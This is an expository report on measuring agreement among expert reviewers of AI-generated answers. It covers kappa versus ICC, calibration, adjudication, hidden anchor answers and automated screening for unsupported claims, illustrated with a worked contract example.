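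Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting at least two measures, since none is perfect and the same value can be good enough in one setting and not in another. For a rubric pilot, a useful report would contain:

- the counts behind the statistics (both pass, both fail, and the splits in each direction), separately for each criterion about a serious error
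- raw agreement, plus kappa or alpha with a confidence interval
- how often a second reviewer confirmed a "fail"
- the number of reviewers, and whether any ICC describes one reviewer or an average of several
- the software and its version.

The last item matters. Abdullah, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "K-Alpha Calculator"*, found that version 2.0 of that tool miscalculates alpha for one type of numerical scale when the lowest possible rating isn't 1.

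The organisation can then set a standard for agreement based on the decision at stake. If only one expert will read each answer and a missed error could cost a client a year's fees, having one in three "fail" ratings confirmed is not good enough, however the kappa value is labelled. The same rate might be tolerable for a criterion about tone.

### How the Ghent study found both low and high agreement

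One of the largest published pilots of this kind produced two figures that seem to contradict each other. For *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) recruited clinicians from three Flemish hospitals and two associations of general practitioners. Thirty-one completed the study: 16 hospital specialists, 13 general practitioners and 2 other health professionals. Each read the same 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters. A physician had adapted the letters from real records, and GPT-4o, by now an old model, had summarised them all using a single prompt.

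For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 yes/no questions about layout, such as whether a requested section was present, and 33 about content, making more than 87,000 yes/no judgments in total. If they judged content wrong, they had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or invented. They also rated each summary as a whole from "very bad" to "very good" and could add a comment.

The summaries did fairly well on layout, with 88% "yes" judgments, and less well on content, with 78%. Missing information was the most common fault. The medication section was the weakest, with 68% "yes" judgments, and reviewers reported invented information in 7.8% of their judgments of it.

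Agreement followed a similar pattern. On a typical layout question, 97% of the clinicians gave the same verdict, compared with 84% on a typical content question and 69% on a typical medication question. Across all the yes/no questions, the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with a range of 0.07 to 0.56. The ICC for the same questions was 0.945, which most readers would call excellent.

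The layout questions, where nearly all the answers were "yes", can't be the main reason for the gap between the ICC and kappa. Deschepper and colleagues partly attribute the gap to these questions, arguing that such lopsided answers lower kappa and inflate the ICC. But the content questions were less lopsided and show the same gap, with an ICC of 0.908 and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for many raters) of 0.22. The layout questions about the conclusion section were the most lopsided, yet had the lowest ICC, 0.65.

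A better explanation is that the two figures describe different things: kappa compares one clinician with another, while the ICC probably describes the average verdict of all 31. The article doesn't name the version of ICC, but the arithmetic fits closely. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, the average of k reviewers has:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.36 and k = 31, the result is 0.95. For yes/no data, kappa and the single-reviewer ICC are nearly equal, so a median kappa of 0.36 would be very hard to reconcile with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.945. Individual clinicians often differed, but averaging largely cancelled out their errors and quirks. Another 31 similar clinicians would probably produce almost the same average verdicts.

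The effect is not specific to medicine. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes 17 American law professors who graded the same essays in 1968. Reliability rose from 0.58 for one professor to 0.96 for the average of all 17, which is the increase the formula predicts.

The single-reviewer figure is the relevant one for a service that has one expert read each answer. In Ghent, it was about 0.36 for the yes/no questions. The overall rating had an ICC of 0.776, which by the same formula implies only about 0.10 for one clinician. The 30 summaries came from one model and one prompt, so they may not have differed much in quality, which by itself would lower the figure. Even so, one expert's overall rating justifies little more than a second look at an answer.

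Recent studies of chatbots have started to report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) both for a single rater and for the average of all raters. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored answers about recovery from spinal surgery. For patient safety, the ICC was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.49 for the average of three, so the article treats its comparison of models on safety as provisional.

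### Where the disagreement comes from

Reviewers may disagree because some are stricter than others, some criteria are vague, or particular answers are hard to judge, and each cause needs a different remedy. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to measure each cause using 60,896 yes/no judgments that OpenAI published with its health benchmark. 186 physicians had judged whether answers met the 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. The data cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer, and nearly all were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

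The analysis first divided up the variation in the verdicts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. The 2.4% figure means that physicians differed little in overall strictness, so replacing the harshest and most lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

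The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because the statistical model had no separate term for those differences. A rough calculation separates the two. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", so two physicians judging at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36. On that basis, roughly a fifth of all the variation reflects real differences between answers that the criterion doesn't explain, and about three fifths is disagreement over particular cases, which is still far more than strictness accounts for.

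Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that might explain the disputes, and their clearest result concerns uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labelled some conversations as lacking information that the user could have supplied, and others as involving a question with no settled answer in medicine.

| Type of conversation | Cases in dispute | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
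|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This is surprising, since doctors might seem most likely to disagree where evidence is lacking. One possible reason is that doctors can agree that a question is unsettled, and so agree on whether an answer reflects that. When context is missing, such as whether the user is pregnant, each doctor may make a different unstated assumption.

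The finding comes from medicine alone, and nobody tested whether adding the missing facts reduced disagreement. Conversations with missing context may also have vaguer criteria, such as whether the answer asked for enough information. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes have some other cause.

Other features were worse at explaining disagreement. Graders disagreed slightly more on criteria with evaluative wording, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their level of disagreement. A statistical model that combined wording, length and the number of graders predicted disputes with an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a disputed case above an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Software that compared the meaning of the texts scored 0.485, no better than guessing.

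A service therefore can't rely on simple software to predict which answers experts will dispute and send only those to a second reviewer. To find out how often its experts disagree, it needs to have two of them review each answer in a random sample.

The data also don't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves, because none of them judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read borderline breast biopsies and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pilot can test this with little extra work by giving each reviewer ten or twenty of the same answers again a few weeks later.

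### Four remedies

After the pilot, the reviewers should record why they differed on each disputed verdict. Free-text explanations may not be enough. In Ghent, many clinicians ignored the instructions for marking errors, and the team could not analyse their comments. A short menu of reasons would work better: "overlooked something", "read the criterion differently", "lacked information" or "same facts, different judgment".

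**Fixing the wording** is usually the easiest remedy. In Ghent, the prompt told the model to "show temporary medication", but clinicians differed over what that included, so they disagreed even about correct summaries. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged", which some clinicians called an invention. A rule about drugs that disappear from a list would settle similar cases.

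The same thing happens outside medicine. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, coders agreed for only 83% of theses on whether the student had reported an effect size, mainly because they differed over whether a correlation counts as one.

Experts agree more on criteria about visible behaviour than on criteria about intentions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to apply 21 criteria to conversations in which one person supports another. Median kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice, but 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Breaking a large judgment into parts also seems to improve agreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue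 Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87 using rubrics that list the separate legal issues in a case.

These gains look much larger than the 1% in HealthBench, probably because OpenAI had already limited those 34 criteria to ones on which physicians strongly agreed. That would have removed the worst wording before the analysis began.

The panel should test new wording on new answers. In *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*, two reviewers discussed the items on which they differed most and re-scored them until their ICC reached 0.75, before starting the actual review. Setting a threshold before launch is a good idea, but reviewers who have just agreed on the right score for an item will naturally give it that score when they re-score it. Training has the same problem, which the next section covers.

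**Reviewers should see everything the model saw**, including earlier messages and attached documents. If that material lacks an essential fact, the rubric should define what counts as a good answer without it, so that reviewers don't have to guess what the user meant. For example, it could require the answer to include either a request for the contract's renewal date or the deadline for each possible date.

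Averaging scores from several reviewers works when disagreement is mostly random, but it uses up reviews quickly. In *Better Together*, where raters applied a rubric to intelligence reports, the reliability of the average was 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen. If one reviewer's reliability were at the Ghent level of 0.36, a service would need eight reviewers per answer to reach 0.80, and its 500 weekly reviews would cover only 62 answers. Using several reviewers makes more sense for the anchor answers and for disputed serious errors, with one reviewer for most of the rest.

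A majority vote is also a poor way to catch errors that are hard to notice. If each expert has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle error, independently of the others, a majority of three will spot it only 35% of the time, less often than one expert alone. The chance that at least one of the three spots it is 78%. For serious errors, one reasoned "fail" should be enough to hold the answer back until somebody checks the reason, even though this will produce more false alarms.

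Sometimes experts have the same facts, read the criterion in the same way and still disagree. The service can then record both verdicts, but its failure rate will depend on how it counts these disagreements. In the example of 100 answers, the rate is 2% if both reviewers must fail an answer, 6% according to either reviewer alone, and 10% if one "fail" is enough. A report that gives only one of these figures should say how it counted the disagreements.

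### Noise or legitimate disagreement

Whether to keep or remove a split between experts depends on how one interprets disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas take their vocabulary from *Noise* (2021), in which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat unwanted variation between professionals as a kind of error. On this view, a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. Much work on AI follows this view in practice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts choose the better of two research reports. They flagged any batch with a kappa below 0.4 and discarded pairs that had no majority even after a fourth vote.

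Discarding disputed items is defensible when training a model on clear examples. It would be a mistake in a review of real answers, because the disputed answers tend to be the borderline ones. A service that dropped them would report an error rate only for its easy cases.

The opposing view is that qualified people can disagree without either being wrong. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model answer. Contract advice often allows for this kind of disagreement. One careful lawyer may tell a client to give notice early to be safe, while another may advise waiting to keep some bargaining power. If a rubric accepts only the first answer, its scores measure agreement with the rubric's author.

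The best evidence for legitimate disagreement comes from the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners give the same 15 essays marks out of 10, using the same official regulation and model answers. Overall alpha was 0.36, which by the usual convention would mean that either the examiners or the rubric were unreliable. But alpha was 0.75 on the ten essays for two of the questions and −0.34 on the five for the remaining question, where the examiners disagreed more than would be expected by chance.

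The examiners disagreed about essays that reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, omitting the exception that decided the case. The regulation doesn't cover this situation. Two examiners considered such an essay good work with a gap and gave it 6 to 8 points. The third considered the reasoning unusable and gave it 1 or 2. Both readings are coherent, and an average of about 5 would represent neither. With only 15 essays, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is clear enough.

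The Thai case also shows that the two views are closer than they look. The examiners' disagreement was reasonable because the regulation did not cover the point, and one more sentence in the regulation would end it. But writing that sentence means deciding what the exam is for, which a two-to-one vote does not settle. Similarly, if a panel applying a rubric to AI answers disagrees over whether a correct conclusion without its legal basis is a serious error, the organisation should decide openly, record its reasons and apply the decision to every answer.

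HealthBench suggests that legitimate disagreement, at least in medicine, is less common than experts might claim, since true medical uncertainty didn't raise the rate of disputes. It therefore makes sense to first treat a dispute as a fault in the wording or context, and to accept it as a real difference of opinion only if it persists on new answers after both are fixed. The rubric should then list each defensible answer as acceptable, and reviewers should fail only an answer that none of them would defend.

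## Recruiting, calibrating and monitoring reviewers

Even after a successful pilot, a rubric depends on the people who apply it every week. *Reviewer calibration* means training those people and checking their scores so that they all apply the rubric the same way. (This is different from calibrating a model's stated confidence.) Most published examples come from benchmarks and research projects, not running services, and the gains they report are mostly modest.

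### Who counts as qualified

A qualified reviewer can recognise a wrong answer without help, so the requirements for reviewers should cover experience with the type of question as well as the profession. For the contract service, reviewers might need to be lawyers who are licensed where the contracts apply and have negotiated similar ones in the past few years. A tax lawyer may hold the same licence but could easily miss a problem in a renewal clause.

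Some criteria need less expertise. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI tutors undermine learning, used three groups to check its test questions. Undergraduates with at least two years of relevant courses checked that the science was sound. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each question posed the intended risk, such as tempting the tutor to give away the solution. Crowd workers with science degrees did a simplified version of the doctoral students' task. Similarly, a contract service could have a paralegal check dates against the contract and a lawyer judge whether a missing clause matters.

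Formal qualifications are a poor guide to how well someone applies a rubric. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, had seven graduate students in clinical psychology score chatbots' replies to people seeking counselling. All seven came from accredited programmes and received the same training. In the first round, their rates of agreement with three experts' labels still ranged from 68% to 81%. Organisations should therefore use credentials to screen applicants for training, then choose panel members by their test results.

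### From training to live work

A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Reviewers study the rubric with worked examples, including clear passes, clear failures and borderline cases.
2. Each reviewer scores a pilot set alone and blind, as in the pilot of the rubric.
3. The reviewers discuss their disagreements, and whoever maintains the rubric records each ruling and revises the guide.
4. Each reviewer scores a fresh set that nobody has discussed.
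5. Reviewers who meet a standard set in advance join the panel. The rest train again on different answers or leave.
6. The organisation mixes anchor answers into the panel's live work and keeps checking the scores.

Hazra and colleagues had their annotators study three examples for each type of risk, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, with explanations. The annotators then labelled 30 pilot items alone (15 for crowd workers) and discussed the disagreements. To start the main task, they had to match at least 80% of the settled labels in the pilot and get 8 out of 10 right on a separate test. All 3 doctoral students, 6 of 7 undergraduates and 24 of 33 crowd workers passed the test. The annotators didn't label a fresh set of items after the discussion, so the procedure didn't measure whether the discussion had helped.

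A ten-item test is also a weak filter. If the pass mark is 80%, someone who judges 70% of such items correctly in the long run will still pass about 38% of the time. With 50 items, that chance falls to about 8%.

The mix of good and faulty answers in the test also matters. If only two of the ten answers contain a serious error, a reviewer who passes everything scores 80% and joins the panel. Hazra and colleagues avoided this problem in the undergraduates' test by using five sound questions and five faulty ones. A service should set separate standards for faulty and good answers. It might require reviewers to fail 90% of the faulty answers and pass 80% of the good ones, since a missed error reaches a client but a false alarm only requires a second look.

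### What calibration rounds have achieved

Three projects published results from before and after a calibration meeting. The first is the counselling study by Badawi and colleagues. In the second, *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the emotions in recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease. In the third, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people judge 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which AI agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. The two annotators found it hardest to judge whether the agent had followed company policy.

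| Task | Measure | Before | After | Material in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in speech | Fleiss' kappa | 0.094 | 0.313 | New recordings, partly new annotators |
| AI agents' compliance with policy | Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 | The same 120 conversations |
| AI agents' compliance with policy | Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 | The same 120 conversations |
| Chatbots' counselling replies | Average match with experts | 73.6% | 77.4% | Unclear |

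In the speech project, kappa more than tripled. The patients were describing a picture of children stealing cookies, and words such as "robbing" had led annotators to hear emotion in a flat voice. At the workshop, the annotators agreed to judge emotion by tone of voice instead. They also agreed that laughter can signal helplessness as well as joy.

The second batch consisted of new recordings, so the gain can't be due to memory, but the group of annotators had also changed. Kappa then fell to 0.231 on a third batch with another team. On recordings of healthy speakers, which had no separate workshop, annotators reached 0.254 after Jeong and colleagues excluded one outlier. The workshop may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

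Im's annotators scored the same conversations twice, which tends to inflate the gain in agreement. People remember cases they have discussed, and a rule written to settle those cases will fit them. Im also repeated only the question with the lowest agreement, and a result that is low partly by chance tends to rise when measured again.

Even so, kappa didn't rise. At their meeting, the two annotators decided that a conversation complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Both then passed more conversations, which raised raw agreement. The published statistics imply that the number of conversations both annotators failed dropped from at least 30 to 13, and that the share of "fail" verdicts the other annotator confirmed dropped from at least 59% to about 46%. The new rule may be better, but it didn't help the annotators identify the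 same failures.

In the counselling study, agreement with the experts rose by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points for six of the seven reviewers. It fell from 69.9% to 69.0% for the seventh, whom the project dropped, raising the average gain from 3.8 to 4.6 points. Each reviewer scored about 400 items per round, so chance alone could move one person's result by about 6 points. The margin is probably wider because the items in a round came from only ten conversation turns. The article describes the two rounds as sharing a calibration set in one place and as using different sets in another. If the reviewers saw the same replies twice, part of the gain comes from remembering them.

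Raters can also still differ greatly in strictness after a calibration meeting. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, gave three raters a rubric and a structured calibration meeting before they scored 209 voice calls from 1 to 5. One rater averaged 3.74 for clarity of speech and another averaged 4.85 on the same calls. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight qualities they rated. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alpha to most ratings being close to the maximum, which is reasonable but doesn't explain the gap between the two raters' averages.

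Calibration also takes time. Badawi and colleagues spent 218 hours on human evaluation, including 55 on writing the manual, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers. To find out whether its own workshop is worth the hours, an organisation can randomly split a set of unseen answers in two and have the same reviewers score one half before the workshop and the other half after it.

### Separating strictness from the quality of the answers

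If one reviewer passes 90% of answers and another passes 75%, the second may be stricter or may have received worse answers. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), estimates both effects together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people who rate summaries. In this report's terms, the equation is:

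log(P(k) ÷ P(k−1)) = answer quality − reviewer strictness − criterion difficulty − threshold for score k

P(k) is the probability that the reviewer gives score k, and P(k−1) the probability of the next lower score. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up from k−1 to k. A pass/fail verdict has only one step, so the threshold can be included in the criterion's difficulty, and the left side becomes the log-odds of a pass.

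Suppose reviewer A passed 90% of her answers last week and reviewer B passed 75% of his, and they had no live answers in common. Both also scored the same 40 anchor answers, of which A passed 32 (80%) and B passed 20 (50%). B looks stricter, but adding the 30-point gap to his 75% would give an impossible 105%. The model avoids this by working with odds:

- A's odds of passing an anchor answer were 32 to 8, or 4. B's were 20 to 20, or 1. The difference in strictness is log 4, or about 1.39.
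- B's odds of passing a live answer were 75 to 25, or 3. Multiplying by 4 gives 12.
- Odds of 12 correspond to a pass rate of 12 ÷ 13, or 92%.

A would therefore have passed about 92% of B's answers, slightly more than the 90% of her own that she passed. B's pass rate is probably lower because he is stricter.

This shortcut treats all the answers in a batch as equally good, whereas software for the full model estimates the quality of each one. With only forty shared answers, the factor of 4 could plausibly be anything from about 1.5 to 11, which puts the corrected pass rate between 82% and 97%. If A and B shared no answers, and no third reviewer linked them, the model could not separate the effect of a strict reviewer from that of a bad batch.

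The correction is more worthwhile when reviewers differ more in strictness. It would change little for the HealthBench physicians, who were about equally strict, but much more for the raters of voice calls, whose average scores differed by over a point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), cited in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), address the same problem in human labels for AI evaluation, using the broader family of models that includes this one.

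The basic model gives each reviewer a single level of strictness, so it can't correct for erratic scoring. In an example in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), one rater's case-by-case biases varied nearly three times as much as those of any other rater. Such a reviewer needs retraining or replacement. Corrections for strictness should be used only in averages and comparisons. If a strict reviewer fails an answer for a serious error, the reviewer's strictness doesn't justify releasing the answer.

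The thresholds also help check the rating scale itself. They should rise from one score to the next, and if they don't, reviewers are not using the points as an orderly scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of social media comments that people rated for hatefulness. Its creators reduced one question from five possible responses to two because the thresholds didn't work for human raters. High agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. When nine language models rated comments with the original five responses, their agreement on a question about violence was fairly high (alpha = 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order.

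### Settling disputes

*Adjudication* settles cases on which reviewers disagree. If two reviewers read each of 100 answers and disagree on 23, roughly the rate among the HealthBench physicians, those 23 need adjudication. Adjudication methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they allow.

| Method | Cost for 100 answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 223 reviews, with a third reviewer only for disputes | Can outvote the one person who noticed an error |
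| Senior adjudicator | 200 reviews, plus 23 by a more expensive expert | Turns one person's habits into the standard |
| Discussion to consensus | 200 reviews, plus 23 discussions between two people | The more confident person may win |
| Dawid-Skene model | About 300 reviews, plus an analyst's time | Can reward reviewers for sharing a mistake |

**Majority voting** takes fewer reviews when the third reviewer reads only the answers on which the first two disagree. For pass/fail verdicts, this gives the same result as having all three read everything, which would take 300 reviews for 100 answers. Hazra and colleagues collected three labels from crowd workers for each of 3,600 items. Because the workers could also choose "unsure", 152 items had no majority, and a senior researcher decided those.

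Jeong and colleagues also used voting, but settled ties between "neutral" and an emotion in favour of the emotion. A service could similarly count a tie between pass and fail as a fail. Their procedure left 146 of the 1,492 utterances unlabelled, and 137 of those came from people with Alzheimer's disease, whose speech was the reason for the project. An error rate that excluded unresolved answers could likewise leave out many of the cases that matter most.

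**Discussion** is slow when disputes are common. Im's two annotators disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 conversations, which left 80 verdicts to discuss. They wrote down a reason for every decision and kept their original verdicts. The written reasons justify some of the time spent, because they can become worked examples in the rubric.

**The Dawid-Skene model**, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to reliable reviewers. In a common version, it starts from the majority verdicts and uses them to estimate how often each reviewer rejects faulty answers and how often they reject good ones. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is faulty, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

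Take an answer that one careful reviewer fails and two weaker reviewers pass. The careful reviewer fails 90% of faulty answers and 1% of good ones, and each of the others fails 40% of faulty answers and 5% of good ones. If 2% of all answers are faulty, the odds that this one is faulty are:

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) × (0.60 ÷ 0.95) × (0.60 ÷ 0.95) = 0.73

That is a probability of 42%. A majority vote would have released the answer.

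The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the model can overestimate their reliability because they agree, and give less weight to the careful reviewer. When errors are rare, randomly drawn answers also include too few of them to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity. Including anchor answers whose status is already settled helps with both problems.

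A service will probably want to combine these methods. A third reviewer can settle disagreements on most criteria. For a possible serious error, a senior adjudicator should record a verdict before reading the two reviewers' reasons, and make the final decision afterwards. The panel can save discussion for disputes that reveal a gap in the rubric. Dawid-Skene is mainly useful for analysing answers that several people have already scored.

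### When the whole panel is wrong

The main objection to calibration is that it can teach a panel to share the same mistake. The speech project shows how this could happen. Its annotators agreed to label an utterance as neutral if the speaker's voice was flat, whatever the words. But Jeong and colleagues themselves note that Alzheimer's disease can flatten the voice. If a sad patient speaks flatly, annotators who follow the rule will all choose the wrong label, and their agreement will raise kappa.

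Settled scores can have the same effect. In the counselling study, the three experts who wrote the scoring scheme also produced the labels that reviewers had to match. The reviewer the project dropped agreed least with the experts, both in the second round and overall, so the decision was probably right. But the same test would also remove someone who kept noticing a real problem that all three experts had missed.

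Outcome data are the best protection, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A contract service can check whether the other party accepted the notice, and an accountant can check whether the tax authority accepted the filing. None of the calibration projects described here checked its labels against such outcomes. Outcomes often arrive months later, and only for advice that somebody followed. They can also mislead, since a client may miss a deadline that nobody enforces. They are therefore more useful for testing a ruling over many cases than for scoring individual reviewers.

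Outside reviewers can give an earlier warning. Two or three qualified people from another organisation could score about 50 answers the panel has already scored, using the rubric but not the panel's rulings. If they agree with one another but differ from the panel, the cause is probably a convention the panel has adopted. The outsiders should then read the ruling behind that convention and say whether they would defend it. This check won't reveal mistakes that the whole profession makes.

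The organisation should also keep every reviewer's score from before any discussion, so that readers can learn which conclusions depend on the discussion. Im used such scores to test whether adjudication had affected the study's main comparison, which ranked four automatic ways of evaluating AI agents. After Im removed all the adjudicated labels, the ranking stayed the same for task completion and for whether the agent had been right to change the customer's data. It changed for policy compliance, so Im draws no firm ranking there.

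### Hidden anchors, fatigue and rare errors

A reviewer who passed the admission test in January may score differently by June. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that strictness can drift and needs monitoring. Hidden anchor answers are a direct way to monitor it. Reviewers should know that their work contains anchors, but not which answers are anchors.

In the invented service, five reviewers might each read 100 answers a week. If 5 of those 100 are anchors with a known serious error, the checks take up 5% of reviewing capacity. After ten weeks, each reviewer has seen 50 anchors. A reviewer who caught 40 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses half of the serious errors, but not to rank the good reviewers.

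The anchors need to be as subtle as real errors. In the study by Sayyad and colleagues, 57 of the 209 calls contained audio defects that the researchers had added. The raters' scores for audio clarity had an average correlation of 0.47 across all the calls but only 0.07 across the 152 without added defects, so most of their agreement came from noticing the planted defects. A service should take most of its anchors from real mistakes that reached a user or that an earlier reviewer missed.

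Anchors have to stay secret, because a reviewer who recognises one is no longer being tested. Telling a reviewer about a missed anchor is good training, but that anchor can no longer serve as a test. The simplest approach is to keep one fixed set for comparisons over time, never give feedback on it, and use a separate, changing set for training. Anchors must also stay out of the error-rate estimate, and the system must not send them to users.

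There is little evidence on how fatigue affects reviewers of AI answers. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites older research on classroom observation that links fatigue to more variable and less precise scores over time. Sayyad and colleagues argue that an automated grader has no equivalent of human fatigue, but they didn't measure fatigue in their raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* tested for one kind of order effect, and the interval for every rater included zero.

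A service can measure fatigue by placing anchors at random points in each shift and comparing early and late results. With the 250 anchors the whole panel would see in ten weeks, a fall in sensitivity from 80% in the first half of a shift to 70% in the second would only just be distinguishable from chance. Until the service has those results, short sessions are an easy precaution. Answers from different models should also appear in random order, so that no model's answers are reviewed mainly when reviewers are tired.

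Reviewers may also stop noticing errors because they rarely see any. The best-known evidence comes from simulated baggage screening. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Reading a contract summary is a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a reviewer of randomly drawn answers sees a serious error in only about 2% of them, which is close to the 1% rate at which people missed the most targets.

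Adding five hidden anchors per hundred answers also helps, because it raises the number of serious errors a reviewer sees from about two to about seven. Mixing flagged answers with randomly drawn ones raises it further. However, the anchors then measure how well people review when errors are fairly common, and reviewers' sensitivity may be lower in a service that uses fewer anchors.

### Conflicts of interest

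Reviewers often have a stake in the result. Im's two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. Sayyad and colleagues work at Salesforce, and Salesforce contractors rated the calls. These arrangements don't prove that the scores were biased, and neither study tested for bias. Im disclosed the connection, hid the automatic evaluators' verdicts from both annotators and published their original labels.

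Training and a structured scoring scheme don't remove reviewers' bias towards the side that hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with standard risk scales. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

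Reviewers of AI answers should not know which model wrote an answer, or whether their employer hopes to release or replace that model. Nobody who built the model, sells it or has a bonus tied to its error rate should review its answers or settle disputes about them. Pay should not depend on the verdict, and paying per answer is risky because it rewards skimming. A small organisation with no independent experts of its own should at least have an outsider score a sample of the answers its staff passed.

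## Screening answers automatically for unsupported claims

A panel of five reviewers can read 500 of 10,000 answers a week, while software can go through them all. A *pre-screen* is an automated check that flags suspect answers before people see them. Most look for *unsupported claims*, statements that the cited or supplied evidence does not back, whether or not they are true.

Unsupported claims remain common even when the model has the source document. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite October figures from the AI company Vectara on hallucinations in document summaries. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Switching to a newer model therefore does not reliably reduce unsupported claims.

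### One answer, step by step

Suppose a client asks the contract service how to end a software contract. Three clauses of this invented contract matter:

- Clause 12 lets either party end the contract on 31 December of any year with at least three months' written notice.
- Clause 13 reads: "The customer shall pay an exit fee of £2,000 unless the supplier has raised its prices that year."
- Clause 21 requires all notices to go by registered post.

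The model replies: "You can end the contract on 31 December if you give written notice by 30 September. Email is enough. There is an exit fee ('The customer shall pay an exit fee of £2,000'), but suppliers often waive it."

A screen splits this answer into single claims, looks for evidence on each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Done well, the result looks like this:

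| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The contract can end on 31 December | Clause 12 | Supported |
| Notice must be in writing | Clause 12 | Supported |
| The last day for notice is 30 September | Clause 12, plus a calculation | Supported |
| Notice by email is enough | Clause 21 | Contradicted |
| The customer must pay £2,000 | Clause 13 | Supported only in part |
| Suppliers often waive the fee | None | Not addressed |

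**Splitting** is the most reliable step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) includes a hand check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model missed 3 claims. Lost context can still lead to a wrong match. For example, "email is enough" doesn't mention termination, so a checker might match it to a clause that allows invoices by email.

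The opposite mistake is to leave several claims joined together. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the checker accepted a multi-part statement when the evidence supported only part of it. The first sentence of the contract answer makes three claims, so the checker could accept a wrong date because the other two claims are right.

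Finding the evidence is harder. A search for text about ending the contract will probably return clauses 12 and 13 but could easily miss clause 21, which covers notices in general. If the search misses clause 21, the screen will label the claim about email "not addressed" instead of "contradicted". A screen that flags only contradictions will then let through the most dangerous sentence in the answer.

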